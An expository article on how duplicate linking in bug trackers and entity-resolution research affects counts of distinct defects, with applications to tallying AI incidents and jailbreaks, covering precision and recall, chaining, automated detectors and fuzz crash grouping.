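# Counting distinct AI incidents and jailbreaks with the duplicate-linking methods of bug trackers

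## How reports become a count, and the two ways linking goes wrong

Duplicate linking means recording that two bug reports concern the same fault, so that a software project counts the fault once. For example, over almost 900 days, 33 users of Eclipse, an open-source programming environment, reported that Ant, a tool for building programs, made Eclipse run out of memory. In *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?*, Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues suspect that the bug database's search feature did not help these users find the existing report, bug #24448. Counting reports would give at least 33 problems, although the Eclipse developers had only one to fix.

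Organisations that collect accounts of AI failures, or prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, now have to decide which reports are duplicates, as bug trackers do. Statisticians have done this for much longer, under the names record linkage, deduplication and entity resolution, and most of the theory comes from them. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) gives the civil war in El Salvador as one example. After the peace agreement of 1992, a United Nations commission took testimony about killings and disappearances. Several witnesses could name the same victim, often with conflicting details, and most of the records had no unique identifier. The number of documented dead therefore depended on deciding which testimonies were about the same person.

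### Terms

A report is one submitted account of a problem, such as a bug ticket, a news article, a post or a jailbreak submission. A failure is one occasion on which a system misbehaves, and a defect is the underlying fault that causes failures. For example, a single user, probably a tester, filed 40 reports of Eclipse bug #3361 within one minute, evidently with a script. The reports described many failures, all caused by one defect.

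An incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or near harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, uses nearly this definition and records alleged events without ruling on every claim. Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* to treat a report as evidence for an event, so a second news article or a later lawsuit is normally added to the existing incident. An incident database therefore counts events, whereas a bug tracker counts causes. If one fault in a driving system leads to crashes in three cities, the developer has one defect to repair, but the archive's editors have three events to place. They can classify events that closely resemble a known one as variants.

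A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. There is no agreed unit for counting jailbreaks, so the total depends on whether one counts exact wordings, the tricks behind them, or the weaknesses in the model that those tricks exploit.

A duplicate is a report that someone has judged to concern something already on record. Rediscovery is narrower and means a later, independent finding of a defect, flaw or jailbreak that someone has already found. Most of the 33 Eclipse users presumably rediscovered the memory problem. Of the 40 reports from the tester with the script, 39 were duplicates but none were rediscoveries. Frequent rediscovery suggests that people run into a problem easily, but a burst of automatic tickets does not.

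### From reports to groups

Anyone who turns reports into a count has to choose a unit, find pairs of reports that might match, judge each pair, join the linked reports into groups, and count the groups.

The first step is to define the unit being counted, because every later judgement depends on it. Security has unusually explicit rules for this. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026, govern how publicly known software vulnerabilities are numbered. Whoever assigns the numbers should consider whether two flaws can be fixed independently. Conditions that depend on each other, such as a buffer overflow that occurs only when an integer overflow does, should count as one vulnerability. Both rules concern the fault and its repair, not how the flaw looked to the person who found it.

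The main difficulty in finding candidate pairs is volume. A thousand reports make 499,500 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of reports. Statisticians reduce it by "blocking": they put similar records into the same block and compare only within blocks, which treats every other pair as a non-match without checking it. Bug trackers use search for the same purpose. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022) report in *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* that the tools in use produce a ranked list of possible duplicates for a person to inspect, either before or after the reporter submits. GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) announced a preview feature that suggests up to three possible duplicates while the user is still filling in the form. A true duplicate that never reaches such a list will probably stay unlinked, however well the reviewer judges the pairs that do.

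The judge, a person or a program, then accepts or rejects each candidate and records each accepted one as a link, a judgement that two reports concern the same thing. In Bugzilla, the tracker that Eclipse used, a developer sets the report's resolution to "duplicate" and enters the number of the other report. Linking can go wrong through a missed merge, which leaves two reports of the same thing apart, or a wrong merge, which joins reports of different things.

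The wording of reports is an unreliable guide to whether they should be linked. Bettenburg and colleagues found 55 Eclipse reports with the same title, "4.0 Porting Guide", and the same description. Developers had marked only one of them as a duplicate. The reports went to different components to reach different development teams, so leaving them separate was deliberate.

The wording of reports can cause both linking errors in a single case. In the spring of 2026, some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive, and others that their usage limits were draining too fast. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the forgetfulness to a caching bug that threw away the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, and the company believes the same bug drained the limits. Two unrelated changes, a lower default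 for reasoning effort and an instruction to write less, also made the product worse during March and April. Because the three changes reached different users on different schedules, together they looked like one broad decline. Someone sorting the complaints by their text could easily have split the caching bug in two and merged it with the other changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar case from the year before, in which three infrastructure bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms and the company could not readily connect the complaints to its recent changes.

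Joining reports into groups is mechanical by comparison. If report A matches B, and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if nobody compared A with C. Bugzilla did not do this automatically, so Bettenburg and colleagues had to follow the links themselves. Such chains affected 1,880 of the 27,838 duplicate links in their data, and the longest had five links. A report with no links forms a group of one, and the count is the number of groups.

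### Precision and recall of links

Researchers usually score a grouping by its pairs. Binette, York and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, give the standard definitions. Let T be the set of pairs that truly belong together and P the set of pairs that the method has put in the same group. Then

precision = |T ∩ P| / |P|, and recall = |T ∩ P| / |T|.

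Precision is the share of linked pairs that are correct, so wrong merges lower it. Recall is the share of true pairs that the method links, so missed merges lower it. Talburt, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Case Count Metric for Comparative Analysis of Entity Resolution Results* that pairs connected only through a chain of links also count as linked. This matters a good deal when groups are large.

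Binette and colleagues illustrate the definitions with eight records. The true groups are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} and {8}, and the method produces {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {5} and {6, 7, 8}. Five pairs truly belong together and the method links five pairs, but only two of the linked pairs, 2–3 and 6–7, are correct, so precision and recall are both 40%. Checking only the total would miss these errors, because there are four true groups and the method also produces four.

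Precision and recall are equal exactly when the number of linked pairs is right, but the number of groups can still be wrong. Six reports contain six linked pairs whether they form three groups of four, one and one or two groups of three. Pair scores also give large groups a lot of weight. Ten reports of one defect make 45 pairs. Splitting off one report loses 9 of them and splitting the ten in half loses 25, but either mistake adds one group to the count.

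### The arithmetic of the count

Let K be the number of distinct things that the reports concern. Anything that nobody reported lies outside K, and estimating how much of that there is from the overlap between finders is a separate problem. The count is then

count = K + E − M,

where E is the number of extra groups left by missed merges and M is the number of groups lost to wrong merges.

The formula is exact if E and M are defined by counting pieces, where a piece is all the reports of one defect that ended up in the same group. If no defect were split, there would be K pieces, so E is the number of pieces minus K. If no group mixed defects, there would be as many groups as pieces, so M is the number of pieces minus the number of groups. Talburt and colleagues count the same pieces, as overlaps between groups, to compare two groupings of one dataset. In their example of 16 records, one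 grouping has 7 groups, the other has 8, and there are 11 overlaps. If the first grouping is treated as the truth, E is 11 − 7 = 4, M is 11 − 8 = 3, and the formula gives 7 + 4 − 3 = 8 groups.

Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports of 400 defects. The first report of each defect is new, and the other 600 are duplicates. If the project links 80% of the duplicates to earlier reports of the same defects, the remaining 120 are each counted as a separate defect. The count is then 400 + 120 = 520, which is 30% too high.

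Suppose the project also makes 120 wrong merges, each joining two groups that concern different defects. The count falls to 400 + 120 − 120 = 400, the true number, but the grouping is still badly wrong, so a correct total is weak evidence of correct linking. If no group takes part in more than one wrong merge, 120 of the final 400 groups mix two defects. There are also still 120 more pieces than defects, so many defects have their reports spread over several groups. A developer who repairs one defect in a mixed group and closes the whole group will leave the other defect in the program.

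In practice nobody can check the total, because K is what the project set out to learn. Talburt and colleagues observe that in most real applications the true linking is unknown for any sizeable sample.

### Chaining

Missed merges add up one at a time. A wrong merge can do more damage, because a false link between two reports also joins all the reports already linked to either of them, an effect called chaining.

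The same 1,000 reports form 499,500 pairs. If each defect has two or three reports, fewer than 1,000 of those pairs concern the same defect, and about 499,000 concern different defects. A program that compares every pair, finds all the true matches, and wrongly links only 0.1% of the pairs that differ will still make about 500 false links. It will also make about 800 correct links, so about 38% of its direct links are already false.

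Then it joins them. Five hundred links among 400 defects, with two ends to each link, means that the average defect has about 2.5 false links to others. If the false links are independent and the groups equal in size, the theory of random networks gives the share S of defects that fall into one large group. A defect stays outside only if none of its links leads in, which gives

S = 1 − e^(−2.5 S).

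The solution is about 0.89. Roughly 89% of the defects, some 357 out of 400, collapse into one group. The others form about 37 small groups, so the count comes to about 38. Precision over all the pairs now sitting in the same group is around 0.2%. (The 500 false links do not remove 500 groups, since a link between two reports already in the same group changes nothing. M here is about 362.)

The collapse begins when the average defect has more than one false link and a large group forms. In this example, that takes about 200 false links, or a false-link rate of 0.04%. At half that rate, the 100 or so false links mostly join defects in twos and threes, and the count is about 300. That is a poor estimate of the true 400, but most groups are still usable.

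In real data, false links tend to gather on vague records, so they are not independent. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant record that contains only the name "Sakura Sushi". Nothing in it contradicts the records of the Portland and Seattle branches, so a program links it to both, and the two branches become one restaurant. A bug report that says only "crashes on startup" can likewise merge any number of separate defects into one.

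In experiments by Pavani and colleagues, joining records through chains cut the F1 score, an average of precision and recall, from 0.667 to 0.002 on a benchmark of 5 million records. On a set of bibliographic references, it raised the score from 0.321 to 0.885 because the chains recovered true links that direct comparison had missed. They conclude that chaining is safe when precision beforehand is above 0.9, but on their own set of geographical settlements, the F1 score fell from 0.889 to 0.771 even though precision was 0.994 before chaining.

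To fix this, they directly compare up to three representative records from each of two groups and refuse the merge if any pair fails. This raised the score for the settlements to 0.972 and restored the score for the 5 million records to 0.667. On a music catalogue, where half of the linked pairs were wrong to begin with, the score reached 0.277, lower than the 0.540 that leaving out the chains would have given.

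Linking errors are harder to notice in advance when the dataset is large. Barnes, Miller and Dubrawski (2015), in *Performance Bounds for Pairwise Entity Resolution*, tuned a matching program on 100 synthetic records and got nearly perfect results on a test set of similar size. As they added records, precision fell until the whole dataset had merged into a single entity. With 10,000 reports of 4,000 defects, a false-link rate of 0.1% produces about 50,000 false links, and the average defect is involved in 25 of them. Checking a small sample by hand may not reveal the problem, because most of the similar but distinct records that cause false links are missing from it. In a simulation by Binette and colleagues, the true precision was 52%, but the usual estimates from samples were always above 80% and mostly close to 100%.

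A human triager is less exposed to chaining because they compare far fewer pairs. Someone who looks at five candidates for each of 1,000 reports makes 5,000 judgements, and an error rate of 0.1% would produce five false links. The real rate will be higher, because search selects pairs that look alike. But it would have to reach several per cent before chaining joined large numbers of unrelated reports, and missed merges are the more likely fault in such a system.

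### When a trend is biased

Often the size of a count matters less than whether it is rising, and a count that is wrong every year can still show growth correctly. Let s be the share of all reports that are redundant, u the share of redundant reports that the project fails to catch, and w the number of groups lost to wrong merges for each true defect. Dividing the count by K gives

count / K = 1 + u · s / (1 − s) − w.

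In the worked example without wrong merges, s is 0.6 and u is 0.2, so the ratio is 1.3. If the next year brings 2,000 reports of 800 defects and the project again misses a fifth of the redundant ones, the count is 1,040. The count has risen by 520 and the true number by only 400, but both have doubled, so the growth rate is right. The growth rate is biased only if s, u or w changes.

Suppose instead that the project receives 2,000 reports the next year, perhaps because the product has more users, but they still describe only 400 defects. Now 1,600 reports are redundant, and the project misses 320 of them. The count rises 38%, from 520 to 720, although the number of defects hasn't changed. Better linking lowers the count. If the project caught 90% of the redundant reports among the original 1,000 instead of 80%, the count would fall from 520 to 460. On a chart, that would look like an improvement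 in the software.

For wrong merges, the number of groups lost per defect has to stay constant. It rises with volume if a program compares every pair of reports and its false-link rate per pair stays the same. Suppose the program finds every true duplicate and wrongly links 0.01% of the pairs that describe different defects. With 1,000 reports of 400 defects, it makes about 50 false links and counts about 350 defects. With 2,000 reports of 800 defects, the same program makes about 200 false links and counts about 600. The number of defects has doubled, but the count has risen by only 71%.

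## Duplicate reports in open-source bug trackers

Many open-source projects publish their bug reports together with the links developers have made between duplicates. Some of these databases go back to 1999. Researchers have used them to measure how often people report the same problem, and to build and test programs that find duplicates.

### How Bugzilla records a duplicate

Users file the reports, but only some people can mark them as duplicates. *Screening duplicate bugs*, an old guide for volunteers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, limits this to people who can edit every part of any bug report. Anyone else can only comment that a report might be a duplicate. Reporters who disagree can contest the marking, and Bugzilla's *Pro Tips* advises them to do so in their own report rather than the one it was marked as duplicating.

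Bug trackers count causes, but projects differ in how far back they trace a cause. Under Mozilla's user guide, two problems "must be exactly the same" to be duplicates. If two bugs share a root cause but still differ, developers should record a dependency between them and keep both in the count, so Mozilla's total can exceed the number of root causes. Developers of Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, were less strict with HBASE-24608 and HBASE-24609. They marked the two as duplicates although, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the reports describe different failures with one underlying fault.

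Developers also have to choose which report to keep open as the master. Mozilla's *SeaMonkey/QA/Triage HowTo* tells them to keep the older report unless the newer one has more of the detail needed for a fix. Another Mozilla rule, which Bettenburg and colleagues quote, is to keep whichever report is closer to a fix. In Eclipse, about 31% of masters are newer than at least one of their duplicates, so the master's date does not reliably show when users first found the problem.

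Bugzilla stores the link from a duplicate to another report in a single field. Mozilla's technical documentation, *Bugs*, shows that each report can be marked as a duplicate of only one other report, while any number of reports can be linked to the same master. The links therefore form trees. *Rediscovery Datasets* (Sadat, Bener and Miranskyy, 2017) shows the tree for a failure that Eclipse users reported 15 times. The first report was #4671, but developers made #6325 the master. Two later reports, #23194 and #23196, are linked to #19274, which is itself a duplicate.

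In this structure, each link removes one report from the count, so the number of distinct defects is the number of reports minus the number of links. The only exception is a loop, in which reports point to each other in a circle. Sadat and colleagues found only one loop in Eclipse and four in KDE, a desktop environment for Linux.

If a developer links a duplicate to the wrong master, the total is still correct, because the report should not have been counted separately. The total becomes too low only when a developer marks a report of a new defect as a duplicate.

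### How many reports are duplicates

Sadat and colleagues collected about 914,000 reports from the Bugzilla databases of Apache, Eclipse and KDE, dating from 1999 to early 2017. They requested every report number in turn, followed the links between reports, and treated each connected group as one defect. The table gives their numbers, along with defect counts and percentages calculated from them.

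| | Apache | Eclipse | KDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 44,049 | 503,935 | 365,893 |
| Duplicates | 3,616 (8%) | 52,499 (10%) | 82,359 (23%) |
| Distinct defects | 40,433 | 451,436 | 283,534 |
| Defects with more than one report | 2,416 (6%) | 31,811 (7%) | 26,114 (9%) |
| Most duplicates of one defect | 19 | 128 | 405 |

If the developers' links are right, counting reports instead of defects would overstate the number of defects by 9% for Apache, 12% for Eclipse and 29% for KDE. In all three databases, most defects have only one report.

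Duplicates are spread very unevenly across defects. In Apache, 38,017 defects have one report, 1,825 have two, and 591 have three or more. Those 591 are 1.5% of the defects but account for half of all the duplicates. Sadat and colleagues call the distribution heavy-tailed in all three projects. On a log-log plot of the number of defects against the number of reports per defect, the points fall roughly on a straight line. KDE's larger share of duplicates comes mostly from this tail. Its defects with more than one report average 4.2 reports, compared with 2.5 in Apache.

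Duplicates also cluster in particular components. In the median component, between 84% (KDE) and 96% (Eclipse) of reports have no duplicate, but some components have far more duplicates. Ranking components by number of reports could therefore put a component with one frequently reported defect above one with many separate defects.

Some duplicates arrive years after the first report. The last of the 15 reports in the Eclipse example came about 1.3 years after the first. *Revisiting the Performance Evaluation of Automated Approaches*, by Rakha, Bezemer and Hassan, shows that 2,492 of the 10,043 duplicates users filed with Mozilla in 2010 described a problem first reported before that year. The share was about a quarter, as it was in Eclipse in 2008. In OpenOffice, a set of office programs, it was 22% over 2008 to 2010. An analyst who looked only at Mozilla's 2010 reports could therefore mistake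 up to 2,492 reports of old problems for reports of new ones.

The delay also makes duplicates look rarer in recent years than they are. Among reports opened in 2016, 92% in Eclipse and 75% in KDE had no duplicate when Sadat and colleagues collected the data in February 2017, compared with 83% and 70% over the whole period. They warn that users may still rediscover some of the newer defects, so part of the apparent improvement could disappear.

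Estimates of the share of duplicates vary widely between studies. Bettenburg and colleagues' data had 27,838 duplicates among 211,843 Eclipse reports up to the end of 2007, or 13%. Zhang and colleagues found 5.2% in Eclipse for 2018 to 2020, partly because they did not count some duplicates whose master reports were from before 2018. Mukherjee and Rahman (2025) give 42% as a general figure for bug trackers, far above both. Using one project's percentage to correct another's count would be unwise.

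### Why people file duplicates, and what they add

Bettenburg and colleagues looked through the Eclipse duplicates to find out why they occur. The causes included poor search, scripts that file many reports of one defect, and users who were unwilling to search or had little experience with bug trackers. Other users resubmitted a problem on purpose because nobody had fixed it. One such report came more than eight months after the master and began, "I raised this issue several times, but it is still a problem."

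Bettenburg and colleagues attribute 521 of the confirmed duplicates, about 2%, to users clicking the submit button more than once. Each had the same title, description, product and component as a report the same person had filed less than ten minutes earlier. A program could catch these duplicates without any information about the software.

Their data also allow an estimate of how many duplicates were independent. The average master had 1.69 duplicates, which added 1.41 new reporters to the group. So about 84% of duplicates came from someone who had not reported the defect before, and the other 16% came from people already in the group. Sadat and colleagues call both kinds "rediscovery". If Eclipse's later duplicates were similar, roughly one in six of the 52,499 in the table would not be independent findings. The true share of independent findings could be lower than 84%, because a new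 reporter may have heard of the problem from someone else.

Duplicates can also help the developer who has to fix the defect. When Bettenburg and colleagues combined each master with its duplicates, the average number of operating systems mentioned rose from 1 to 1.63. The average number of stack traces, which list the functions that were running when a program crashed, rose from 0.50 to 1.42. Many of the added traces repeated what the master already had, but on average the duplicates added 0.28 traces per master with new code locations near the point of failure. The extra information can show whether the defect depends on one system or one sequence of actions.

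The extra text in duplicate reports also helped a program decide which developer should get a bug. Bettenburg and colleagues trained one version of a classifier on master reports alone and another on masters with their duplicates, then tested both on the same masters. With the duplicates, the right developer was among the top five suggestions in 56% of cases, up from 51%. They recommend merging the contents of duplicates into the master, since projects usually close duplicates and ignore their details.

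A project that discourages duplicates may also lose reports of new defects. Bettenburg and colleagues cite Alan Page, then a director of testing at Microsoft, who argued that users may not report a bug at all, even if nobody else has reported it, when they fear a reprimand for filing a duplicate. They had no hard evidence for this, but noted that many Mozilla reports begin with an apology in case they are duplicates. Better linking cannot recover defects that were never reported.

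### How automatic detection works

The older detectors compare words. A common word such as "error" says little about whether two reports describe the same defect, but a rare function name says a lot. Text search therefore gives each word a weight,

weight = (frequency of the word in the report) × (rarity of the word across all reports).

Rakha and colleagues define a word's rarity as the total number of reports divided by the number that contain it. Programs usually take the logarithm of this ratio. BM25F, a standard search method, scores an old report by the weighted words it shares with the new one. It treats the fields separately, so a match in the title can count for more than one in the description. A program tunes these settings on duplicates that developers have already marked.

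REP, which Sun and colleagues published in 2011, adds the categories that users fill in on the form. It compares a new report q with an old report d on seven features:

REP(d, q) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₇f₇.

Two features measure textual similarity using an extended version of BM25F that also considers how often the shared words occur in the new report. The other five compare the product, component, type, priority and version. For product, component and type, the feature is 1 if the two reports agree and 0 otherwise. For priority and version, it is 1 / (1 + the difference), so reports with priorities 1 and 3 score 1/3. The weights w come from training on known duplicates and non-duplicate pairs.

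In an OpenOffice example from Rakha and colleagues, a user reported that "Copying and pasting appends line break". REP ranked "Cannot copy from Writer to any other software unless pasted" first, with a score of 22.38, and the true match, "Linefeed added by copy & paste", second, with 20.45. A person would see at once which one is right, but a program that linked the report to the top result would have joined two different defects.

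A report's text helps much more than its category fields in finding duplicates. When Zhang and colleagues ran REP on Eclipse reports from 2018 to 2020, it placed the right group among the first ten for 72% of duplicates. Removing the description lowered this to 57%, and removing the title lowered it to 61%. Removing the product, component or priority lowered it by at most three percentage points.

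Neural detectors learn their own representation of the text. Siamese Pair converts each report into a list of numbers, using separate networks for the title, the description and the categories, and compares two reports by the angle between their lists. Training makes this angle smaller for duplicates and larger for other pairs. SABD compares the words of both reports before it summarises either of them, and then outputs a probability that they are duplicates. This allows a finer comparison, but SABD must repeat most of its computation for every pair. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it took 12.6 seconds per report on Mozilla, while REP took a quarter of a second. A user still filling in the form is unlikely to wait 12.6 seconds.

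Researchers first used large language models to assist older methods. *CUPID* (2023) uses ChatGPT to pick keywords from a report's description and passes them to REP. This helped with a Hadoop report that contained long error messages, because REP alone had ranked another report with much of the same error text higher. It failed on a report from Spark, another data-processing system, because the keywords left out a test log that would have matched the log in the master report. In a report from Kibana, a data-display program, ChatGPT picked words from the standard template that every user fills in.

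Later systems use a language model to identify duplicates. *Combining Retrieval and Classification* (2024) uses a fast search to select a few candidates and a slower model to decide which of them are duplicates, so the slower model processes only a handful of pairs.

### What recall in the top ten means

Most of these detectors produce a ranked list for a person to check, and researchers score them by recall in the first k places:

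recall at k = (duplicates with a correct match in the first k places) / (all duplicates in the test).

This formula leaves out reports of new defects. The detector still lists candidate duplicates for these reports, and all of them are wrong. Rakha and colleagues call the omission a limitation of all such methods, since a report with no duplicate has no correct match.

Recall in the top ten is a poor guide to automatic merging. The Eclipse test set of Zhang and colleagues has 7,976 reports, of which about 518 (6.5%) are duplicates. REP ranks a correct match first for 46% of the duplicates. If a program linked every report to its top result, about 238 links would be right and more than 7,700 would be wrong, a precision of about 3%. The count of distinct bugs would also stop rising, because every new report would be linked to an earlier one.

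A program could instead link reports only when the score is high enough. *Automated Duplicate Bug Report Detection in Large Open Bug Repositories* (2025) tests several detectors with such a threshold on an Eclipse project and reports accuracy from the high 70s to the low 90s per cent. How good that is depends on the share of duplicates in the test. In the Eclipse data of Sadat and colleagues, a program that labelled every report as new would be 90% accurate but find no duplicates.

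Recall in the top ten is more useful to a person who checks the list, because it shows the largest share of duplicates they can find from the list. If the list contains the right match for 70% of duplicates, a reviewer who relies on it alone will miss at least 30%. Recall was lower for shorter lists. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best detector for each project included the right match among its top five suggestions for between 40% and 60% of duplicates. Reviewers may still find other duplicates from memory or by searching.

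### Why published scores were too high

Most early studies tested detectors only on reports from a single period, often one year. Rakha and colleagues call this the classical evaluation. It leaves out duplicates whose master report is older than the period, and it makes the remaining duplicates easier to find because there are fewer wrong candidates. Their "realistic" evaluation tests the same period but lets the detector search all earlier reports, as it would have to in use. The table shows recall in the top ten results.

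| Tracker and period | Detector | Classical | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, 2010 | BM25F | 59% | 34% |
| Mozilla, 2010 | REP | 66% | 51% |
| Eclipse, 2008 | BM25F | 67% | 55% |
| Eclipse, 2008 | REP | 73% | 62% |
| OpenOffice, 2008–2010 | BM25F | 61% | 48% |
| OpenOffice, 2008–2010 | REP | 66% | 53% |

They repeated the comparison on 100 randomly chosen years from each tracker. The classical scores were too high by a median of 17 to 42%, depending on the tracker, the detector and the measure.

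Recall also tends to fall as a tracker grows. In OpenOffice, BM25F found a match in its top five results for 63% of duplicates in the early years, but only about 30% later. If reviewers depended on such a list, they would miss a growing share of duplicates, and the count of distinct defects would rise faster than the actual number.

Searching only recent reports does not solve this. Rakha and colleagues found that a limit of between 6 and 30 months greatly reduced recall, although a four-year limit made little practical difference. Filtering candidates by how developers had closed the old report worked better, improving recall by a median of 10 to 22%. A defect fixed years ago is unlikely to come back, but one that developers decided not to fix can keep producing reports indefinitely.

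Zhang and colleagues used three detectors, REP, Siamese Pair and SABD, to check for three other biases. To test the effect of age, they compared recall on reports from 2012–2014 and 2018–2020 in Eclipse and Mozilla. Recall differed significantly in five of the six comparisons (p below 0.0083, a strict threshold to allow for the number of tests), with large effects; the exception was SABD on Mozilla (p = 0.012). The detectors did worse on Mozilla's older set, which was also larger, so newer reports were not always harder. A detector's score on reports from one period may therefore not hold for another.

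To test for tracker bias, they compared Bugzilla with two other bug trackers, Jira and GitHub. Again, five of the six differences were significant, all except REP on Jira (p = 0.056). GitHub has no fixed fields for product or component, so detectors that use those fields have less information about GitHub reports.

The third bias comes from changes made to a report after it is submitted. Developers often correct the product or component, which might give a detector tested on the corrected version an unfair advantage. Zhang and colleagues restored the original fields and found no significant difference in any of the six comparisons, as one would expect if detectors rely mainly on the text.

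They then tested five research methods on recent reports from six projects. REP, the oldest, did best on most projects, and on average its recall in the top ten was 22.3% higher than SABD's. SABD did better on VSCode, Microsoft's code editor, which has many reports to train on. REP also beat Bugzilla's built-in plain text search by 22 to 63%, depending on the project. VSCodeBot, the tool Microsoft used for VSCode, did better than most of the research methods, but REP and SABD had higher recall in the top five.

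### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Research since then has moved to larger language models and newer data. *GitBugs* (2025) offers more than 150,000 reports from Bugzilla, Jira and GitHub with duplicates marked, so researchers no longer need to rely on old Bugzilla data. *Amalgamation of Classical and Large Language Models for Duplicate Bug Detection* (Ammu, Sehra and colleagues, 2025) combines several language models and reaches a recall of 68 to 74%, better than the individual models. REP reached 72% on Eclipse in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The data differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they don't suggest a large improvement.

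Some duplicate reports have few words in common. Mukherjee and Rahman put these at up to 23% of all duplicates, and found that about 78% of reports in open-source projects are very short, for example under 100 words. In VSCode, one user described a fault as an "overlap" and another wrote that the program "loads them twice". Zhang and colleagues could tell only from the screenshots that the reports matched. *Double trouble*, from Dalhousie University, trained detectors on reports from the same kind of software, such as email programs, to deal with differences in vocabulary.

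A language model can improve the ranking of candidate duplicates, but it cannot recover a match that the first search missed. In *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025), GPT-4o improved the order of the candidates for crash reports, but it took about 30 seconds and did worse than a smaller model trained on stack traces. *TianoForge* (2026), built for developers of firmware, the software that starts a computer, also has a language model check whether a new report duplicates any of a set of candidates.

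Automatic merging is more advanced for reports written by programs. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search code for bugs, merges repeated findings in two steps. A filter compares each pair of findings on six measures of similarity, including whether both concern the same lines of a file. If any measure passes its threshold, a language model classifies the pair as duplicates or not. On new data, the filter let through 472 of 474 duplicates. But the language model had also labeled which pairs were duplicates, so the result does not show how often a person would agree with those labels. The task is also easier than sorting ordinary reports, because most users of Eclipse or Firefox cannot name the faulty lines.

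Recognising that a report has no match may be the harder part. In *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) studied the related task of linking a GitHub bug report to the code change that fixed it. They labelled 1,051 reports by hand and compared 11 language-model set-ups. The best were 92 to 93% accurate overall. But on reports where developers had accepted related changes, none of which fixed the bug, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answered "no fix" 88% of the time and the much smaller Qwen3-4B only 53%.

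Such errors would matter more in duplicate detection, where most reports have no match. Suppose a project receives 900 reports of new defects and 100 duplicates, and a program finds every duplicate but also wrongly links 12% of the new reports. It makes 108 false links and 100 correct ones, so it counts 792 new defects instead of 900. The real rate could well be lower than 12%, since Mahmud and colleagues measured it on cases with tempting wrong answers. But even at 2%, the program would leave 18 new defects out of the count.

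For this reason, many tools still let people decide whether reports are duplicates. GitHub's 2026 preview, for example, only suggests possible duplicates to the user. *A Case Study on the Limitations of Automated Duplicate Bug Report Detection* observes that automated tools often flag pairs that testers would not call duplicates, and its tool, Bugle, asks testers for their opinion. None of these results shows that a program could safely merge the reports of a large public tracker without supervision.

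### How reliable the human labels are

All these scores treat the developers' links as the truth. Rakha and colleagues assumed that the links were correct and stable because they collected the data in December 2015, at least five years after users had filed the reports. Developers had time to correct mistakes by then, but they may still have missed some duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues partly checked whether developers identify duplicates correctly. GitHub has no dedicated field for duplicates, so they wrote a program to find comments such as "Duplicate of" followed by a number. Two of them inspected 384 of the resulting pairs from each of two projects and found 3 wrong pairs (0.8%) in Kibana and 21 (5.5%) in VSCode. These errors include comments that the program misread as well as developers' mistakes, but the low rates suggest that developers are usually right when they say two reports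 are duplicates.

They did not look for unmarked duplicates, and they acknowledge that developers may forget to mark some. The Eclipse data contain some likely examples. Bettenburg and colleagues found 13 reports with the title "jaxb code assit" and identical descriptions. Developers had marked seven as duplicates. Allowing for one master report, that leaves five unaccounted for. These five may not be duplicates, since developers sometimes want separate reports for separate teams. Thirteen other reports had the title "test", and none was marked as a duplicate, but they may not have concerned any defect.

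Duplicate links can also be missing or outdated. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) quotes an observation that some reports are labelled "duplicate" without a reference to the original, so a program that follows links will count them separately. Links in comments can be outdated because Bugzilla does not update the comment when a developer changes the master report. Bettenburg and colleagues would have added 1,009 outdated links to their Eclipse data if they had taken the links from comments instead of the dedicated field.

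Unmarked duplicates distort detectors' scores too. If a detector finds one, the test either leaves it out of the score or counts it as an error. Marked duplicates are probably easier to detect, because reviewers find many of them by searching for similar words. If so, recall over all duplicates is lower than the published figures, and the share of duplicates with different wording could be higher than 23%.

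Unmarked duplicates inflate the count more in trackers where duplicates are common. If developers marked 80% of duplicates and made no wrong merges, the true number of defects in Eclipse would be about 438,000, and the count of 451,000 in the first table would be 3% too high. The KDE count would be 8% too high. If developers marked only half of the duplicates, the counts would be 13% too high for Eclipse and 41% too high for KDE. To find the share that developers actually mark, someone would have to sample unlinked reports and search the whole database for matches to each one.

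Even if every duplicate were linked correctly, some groups of reports would not describe defects, because people also use trackers for requests and questions. *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (2026) examined five datasets that researchers use to test programs for locating bugs in code. On average, 35% of the reports labelled as bugs did not describe a bug, and the share ranged from 29% to 44%. If Eclipse's reports were mislabelled at a similar rate, the errors would inflate its defect count by far more than the 12% that comes from counting duplicates.

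## Crash grouping in fuzz testing, where the true number of bugs is known

In fuzz testing, a program called a fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs and runs the software on each one to see whether it crashes. Most fuzzers start from a few sample files, change them at random, and keep the changed versions that make the software do something new. A long run can produce thousands of crashing inputs, many of which trigger the same defect. Developers then have to work out which inputs share a defect, as they do with written reports in a bug tracker.

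Fuzzing suits a study of counting errors because researchers can find out how many defects caused the crashes. They can plant defects in a program, or fuzz an old version whose defects developers have since fixed. Either way, they know the true number, K, and can measure how far a grouping rule's count is from it.

### Grouping by stack trace

A stack trace lists the function that crashed at the top, then the function that called it, and so on. Stack-trace hashing turns the top few function names into a short code (the hash) and groups crashes that have the same hash. According to the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), some tools use only the top function, others use three or five, and some use the whole trace.

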